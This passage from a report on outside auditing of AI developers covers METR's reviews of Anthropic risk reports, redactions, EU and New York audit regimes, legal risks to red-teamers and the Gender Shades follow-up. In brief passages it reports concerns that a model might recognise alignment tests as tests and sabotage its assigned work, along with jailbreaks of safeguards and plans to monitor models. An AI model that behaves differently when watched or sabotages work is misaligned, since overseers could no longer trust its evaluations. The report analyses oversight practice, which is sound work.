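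California's SB 53 gives such employees limited protection. It covers certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to outside assessors, so an employee who takes the same concern straight to METR would have to rely on some other legal protection.

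### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example so far of how redactions affect a report. METR estimated that the company's research was moving about twice as fast as before. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

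METR had the right to disclose this, and did so thoroughly. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and marked where in the text a removal mattered. However, it found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents.

Readers could still examine much of the analysis of benchmark scores. METR published its main result with an error range, along with the results of other reasonable methods, so a sceptic could use the lowest figures to argue that the speed-up was small.

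Readers could also see some of what Anthropic's staff had said. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which employees voted with emoji on Slack. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work roughly twelvefold. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, so readers saw some of the weakest material while much of the most informative material stayed hidden.

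The benchmarks alone did not settle the question, so the evidence hidden from the public mattered. Most, but not all, of the METR team thought a doubling was likely, and their judgement drew on that evidence. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether the majority or the doubters had the better case.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

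METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which Brinsa compares. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under double, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

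METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic can fairly reply that its public statement matched its best estimate. But a factor of two is a threshold in the company's safety policy, so the public version left out the doubt that mattered most. Readers learned of it only because METR could read the private report and was allowed to write about the difference. Anthropic deserves some credit for not removing that passage.

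### Should the evidence be public?

Cotra gives three reasons why assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible.

Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, since legal and social barriers make it hard to share details with a competitor privately. A researcher can't copy a rival's method from a statement that the company "monitors its agents", but can try it after reading how the monitor works and what it missed.

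Publication also brings in scientists who don't work for an AI company. They would suffer from a disaster like everyone else, but they gain much less from faster development than the companies' employees do. Cotra expects that safety standards would balance safety and speed differently if these scientists could help write them.

Finally, publishing the evidence lets people judge the assessors. If an assessor publishes only a verdict, nobody outside can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. This argument is strong because frontier auditors have no accreditation and assessors have close ties to developers. Readers would still have to trust the assessor to report honestly what it saw, but they wouldn't have to trust its scientific judgement.

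Cotra accepts that assessors can't publish everything. METR explained its methods in an appendix to its report on the Hugging Face incident, but did not include its code or the prompts it gave its AI agents. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the published evidence about as well as she can.

Anthropic argues that some evidence should stay private because some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes letting assessors see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

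The security argument for redacting results is convincing for a working jailbreak or a way to break into a network. A reader can learn that a safeguard failed after six hours of attack without learning how. The commercial argument is harder to assess. Withholding tips that would speed up rivals fits Anthropic's call for the industry to pace its development, but it would also protect the company's lead. An outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

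More people should probably read the November evidence. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which is when independent opinions help most. If Anthropic can't publish it, a second assessor with no stake in AI development could read it under the same confidentiality rules. This would do little for Cotra's first two aims, but it would at least test METR's judgement.

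### Results that stay with governments

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy, and they share some of the most important test results only with the developer. Britain's AISI said in early 2024 that it would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive information, and would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming its tests. In the United States, CAISI published a detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, but the public often learns of its findings from pre-release tests of American models through the developer's own system card. Publishing more about foreign products than about domestic ones gives readers a lopsided picture, even if every figure is accurate.

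The newer laws also require developers to give officials information that the public won't see. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal deployment. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that combines the information on safety incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

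Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report should include any reports by external evaluators, as far as their confidentiality terms allow. The public gets a summarised version only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Sharing results with officials is better than leaving them with the company, because an official who reads about a serious danger may have the power to act. Testers can also make outcomes public while keeping their methods secret. AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated network, but it gave no instructions for doing so. It could publish similar headline results for most models it tests, including those that do well.

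Secret results may not reach other governments either. The White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, which suggests that even close allies can't count on seeing the evidence at the same time.

### How Europe publishes audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish audit results but still protects their secrets. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

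The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information and anything that might create a serious security weakness, undermine public security or harm users. But it must send the complete version to the Commission and its national regulator, along with its reasons for the removals.

Under a similar rule, Anthropic could still have kept the November evidence from its competitors. But a regulator would have had the full text and could have questioned the company's reasons, whereas METR could only tell readers that something important was missing.

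The European audits have weaknesses that a similar system for AI would need to avoid. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system, although the Act forbids fees that depend on the result. The process is also slow. The first reports came out in late November 2024 and covered some conduct from the summer of 2023. An AI company might release several models in that time. But publishing the reports does let anyone compare how strictly different firms audited similar platforms.

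The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from these companies to study risks to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to request internal data covers large platforms and search engines but not AI models as such, so most people who want to study a model's behaviour have to rely on the outputs they can get from it themselves.

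### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Assessors who work without a contract can publish without the developer's approval, but no agreement protects them if the developer objects.

In the United States, the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. Asking a public chatbot awkward questions is very unlikely to violate the Act. The law is less clear about hijacking an AI agent to reach data that the agent was supposed to protect. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and because it is about security flaws, it may not cover research into whether a chatbot is biased or gives teenagers bad advice.

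Researchers have also asked for an exemption from a copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks on software, so that they could study bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Librarian of Congress turned down the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not change.

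For red-teamers, losing an account is probably a more common risk than being sued. Many developers' terms forbid attempts to get past safeguards, which is what a red-teamer does, and a company can end the research by closing the person's account. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend them for their tests. Some companies now make such promises to people who submit flaw reports, but each company sets its own conditions, and a promise that covers software vulnerabilities may not cover a study of harmful advice.

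Lawsuits are rarer but can be serious. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds, over its research into hate speech on the platform. X said the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and sought damages for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The judge relied partly on a Californian law against suits meant to silence critics. Many states have weaker laws of this kind or none, so a tester sued there might have to pay for a much longer defence.

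## Do audits change what companies do?

Uninvited testers can't order a company to fix anything, but in at least one well-documented case several companies made fixes within months. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worst on women with darker skin. The researchers sent the companies the results privately that December and publicly named the companies the following February.

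*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same set of photographs, which balanced men and women and lighter and darker skin. It added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
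| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies in the first audit. Among companies that audit did not cover, Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

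The causal link between the Gender Shades audit and the companies' updates is fairly strong. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini also think it helped to name several competitors at once, because each company knew that its rivals might fix the problem first.

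The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured their error rates in 2017, so both may have improved just as much from a worse start. But Amazon later became a second test of the same idea. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon updated its gender classifier after the follow-up named it.

*Saving Face* also found that the improvements were narrow. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task that outsiders had publicly audited. If companies mainly fix what an audit measures, the choice of test largely determines what gets fixed. Companies' own figures for their fixes also need checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with 16.97% in the follow-up. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers in which its system was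 at least 99% confident.

Gender Shades may also have influenced larger decisions, though the connection is less clear. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. Civil-rights groups had been citing the audit in their campaigns, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over race and policing, which were probably the immediate cause.

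In a similar case, outside researchers found that Twitter's tool for cropping pictures was more likely to keep white faces in view. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that Twitter's own team confirmed the bias and the company stopped using the tool for most image previews. The outside researchers may have prompted the internal check, but the company acted on a finding its own staff had reproduced. Repeat audits of today's chatbots are harder to interpret because the products change constantly whether or not anyone audits them.

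### Compulsory audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to have those tools independently audited every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If the tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

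Few employers appear to have done this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit. The other could say that its recruiters give more weight to interviews, and an outsider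 would have no practical way to check.

An employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to say so or explain why. Outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no such tool, has never heard of the law, or commissioned an audit and hid the results. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, which leaves researchers able to count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

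Employers' discretion also makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators usually suspect discrimination. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a worse result has good reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

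Even a published bad result may not change anything. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a tool that falls below 0.8. The factories in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, had to meet a legal pollution limit. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the city mainly relied on applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools, which people who need a job may not feel able to do.

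The city's enforcement was also poor. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and the student investigators reported knowing of none. In a December 2025 review, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). He also criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance checks inaccurate. Among 32 companies, his staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

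The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit of the regulator has had a clearer effect than the audits of the hiring tools, although so far the department has only promised changes. Better enforcement would catch employers that admit the law covers them but post nothing. It would do less about employers that say they are exempt, unless they also had to list their tools and justify each exemption.

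No one knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, and gaps in the public record make it very hard to find out. California's SB 53 uses numerical thresholds that leave frontier developers less room to declare themselves exempt, but it does not require outside testing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented effects of outside reviews on frontier developers are changes to documents. In March and May 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. Each time, it published one review of the version it first received and another that took account of Anthropic's revisions. It told readers to rely on the first review, which preserves a record of what Anthropic originally argued.

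The March review covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was given. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It disagreed mainly with the argument based on Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

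The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its report that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

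METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It took the expected changes into account in its updated review but kept its broader objection. METR thought Anthropic had still overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. The revisions therefore seem to have improved the report without fixing its main argument.

METR's comments are strongly linked to these revisions, since Anthropic was responding to a reviewer who had read the draft closely. The evidence that the reviews changed how Anthropic used the model is much weaker. METR agreed with the overall conclusion both times, although in May it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

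The May review may have had a later effect. METR had advised Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, discussed such leading indicators and used them to estimate how much research had accelerated, which is close to what METR had asked for. However, Anthropic also needed the estimate to check the doubling threshold in its own safety policy.

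### Five days in November

On 5 November, METR published its view that the public version of the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions.

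| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's first prospectus warns that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended version adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report and its separate assessment of research speed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says the model has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
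| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold |

Anthropic said it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with the previous day's system card, which concerned only one model. The policy also allows a decision based on expectations, because the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

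METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Anthropic's November decision was therefore not an admission that its August judgement was wrong.

The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the announcement. Three days before METR published anything, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Its own estimates of the speed-up were also rising, with its system cards giving 1.5 or more in September and later about 1.7 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

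But the order of publication doesn't rule out METR's influence either. METR had been working with Anthropic's data and staff since August, and Anthropic had to read both METR documents before 5 November to redact them. It may well have known METR's view when it wrote the amendment of 2 November. Anthropic had a separate reason to be frank, because a company can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors. Only people inside Anthropic could say how much METR's view and the legal risk each mattered.

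It is also unclear how much the announcement will change. Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically make Anthropic slow down, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy describes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry in the policy, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

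Outsiders will find this decision harder to check than the August one because it depends on forecasts about future models, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts among the material it could not share. The August decision concerned acceleration that had already happened, which outsiders can compare with benchmark scores.

### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled the release of a frontier model because of a third-party assessor's finding. Such delays may still have happened, since a company has little reason to announce one and an assessor's contract may forbid the assessor from disclosing one. Outside testers have also got developers to fix specific safeguards before launch, which may make a delay unnecessary.

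In 2025, Apollo Research came closest of any outside tester to stopping a model launch when it advised Anthropic against releasing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic would probably have replaced that checkpoint anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change its safeguards, but OpenAI launched the model before the institute could properly test the final version.

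METR's reviews in March and May came too late to affect a launch, because Opus 4.6 was already in public use. In March, METR counted the uneventful weeks since the release as evidence that the model was safe, and said it would have been less confident without them. That kind of evidence isn't available to an assessor before a release.

METR's test of Mythos 5.2 was better timed, because METR recorded its observations nearly seven weeks before the system card came out. But METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, which gave Anthropic little reason to wait.

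Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Companies decide not to release models for many reasons, including cost, so the disclosure doesn't show that an assessor prevented the release.

An outside finding took two frontier models off the market in June 2026, when the flaw report from Amazon's researchers led to US export controls and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The causal link is much clearer than in the other cases because the government acted in response to the report. But the models were already on sale, and Amazon is a business partner of Anthropic, not a third party. The researchers also didn't have to persuade Anthropic to act, because the government could force it to.
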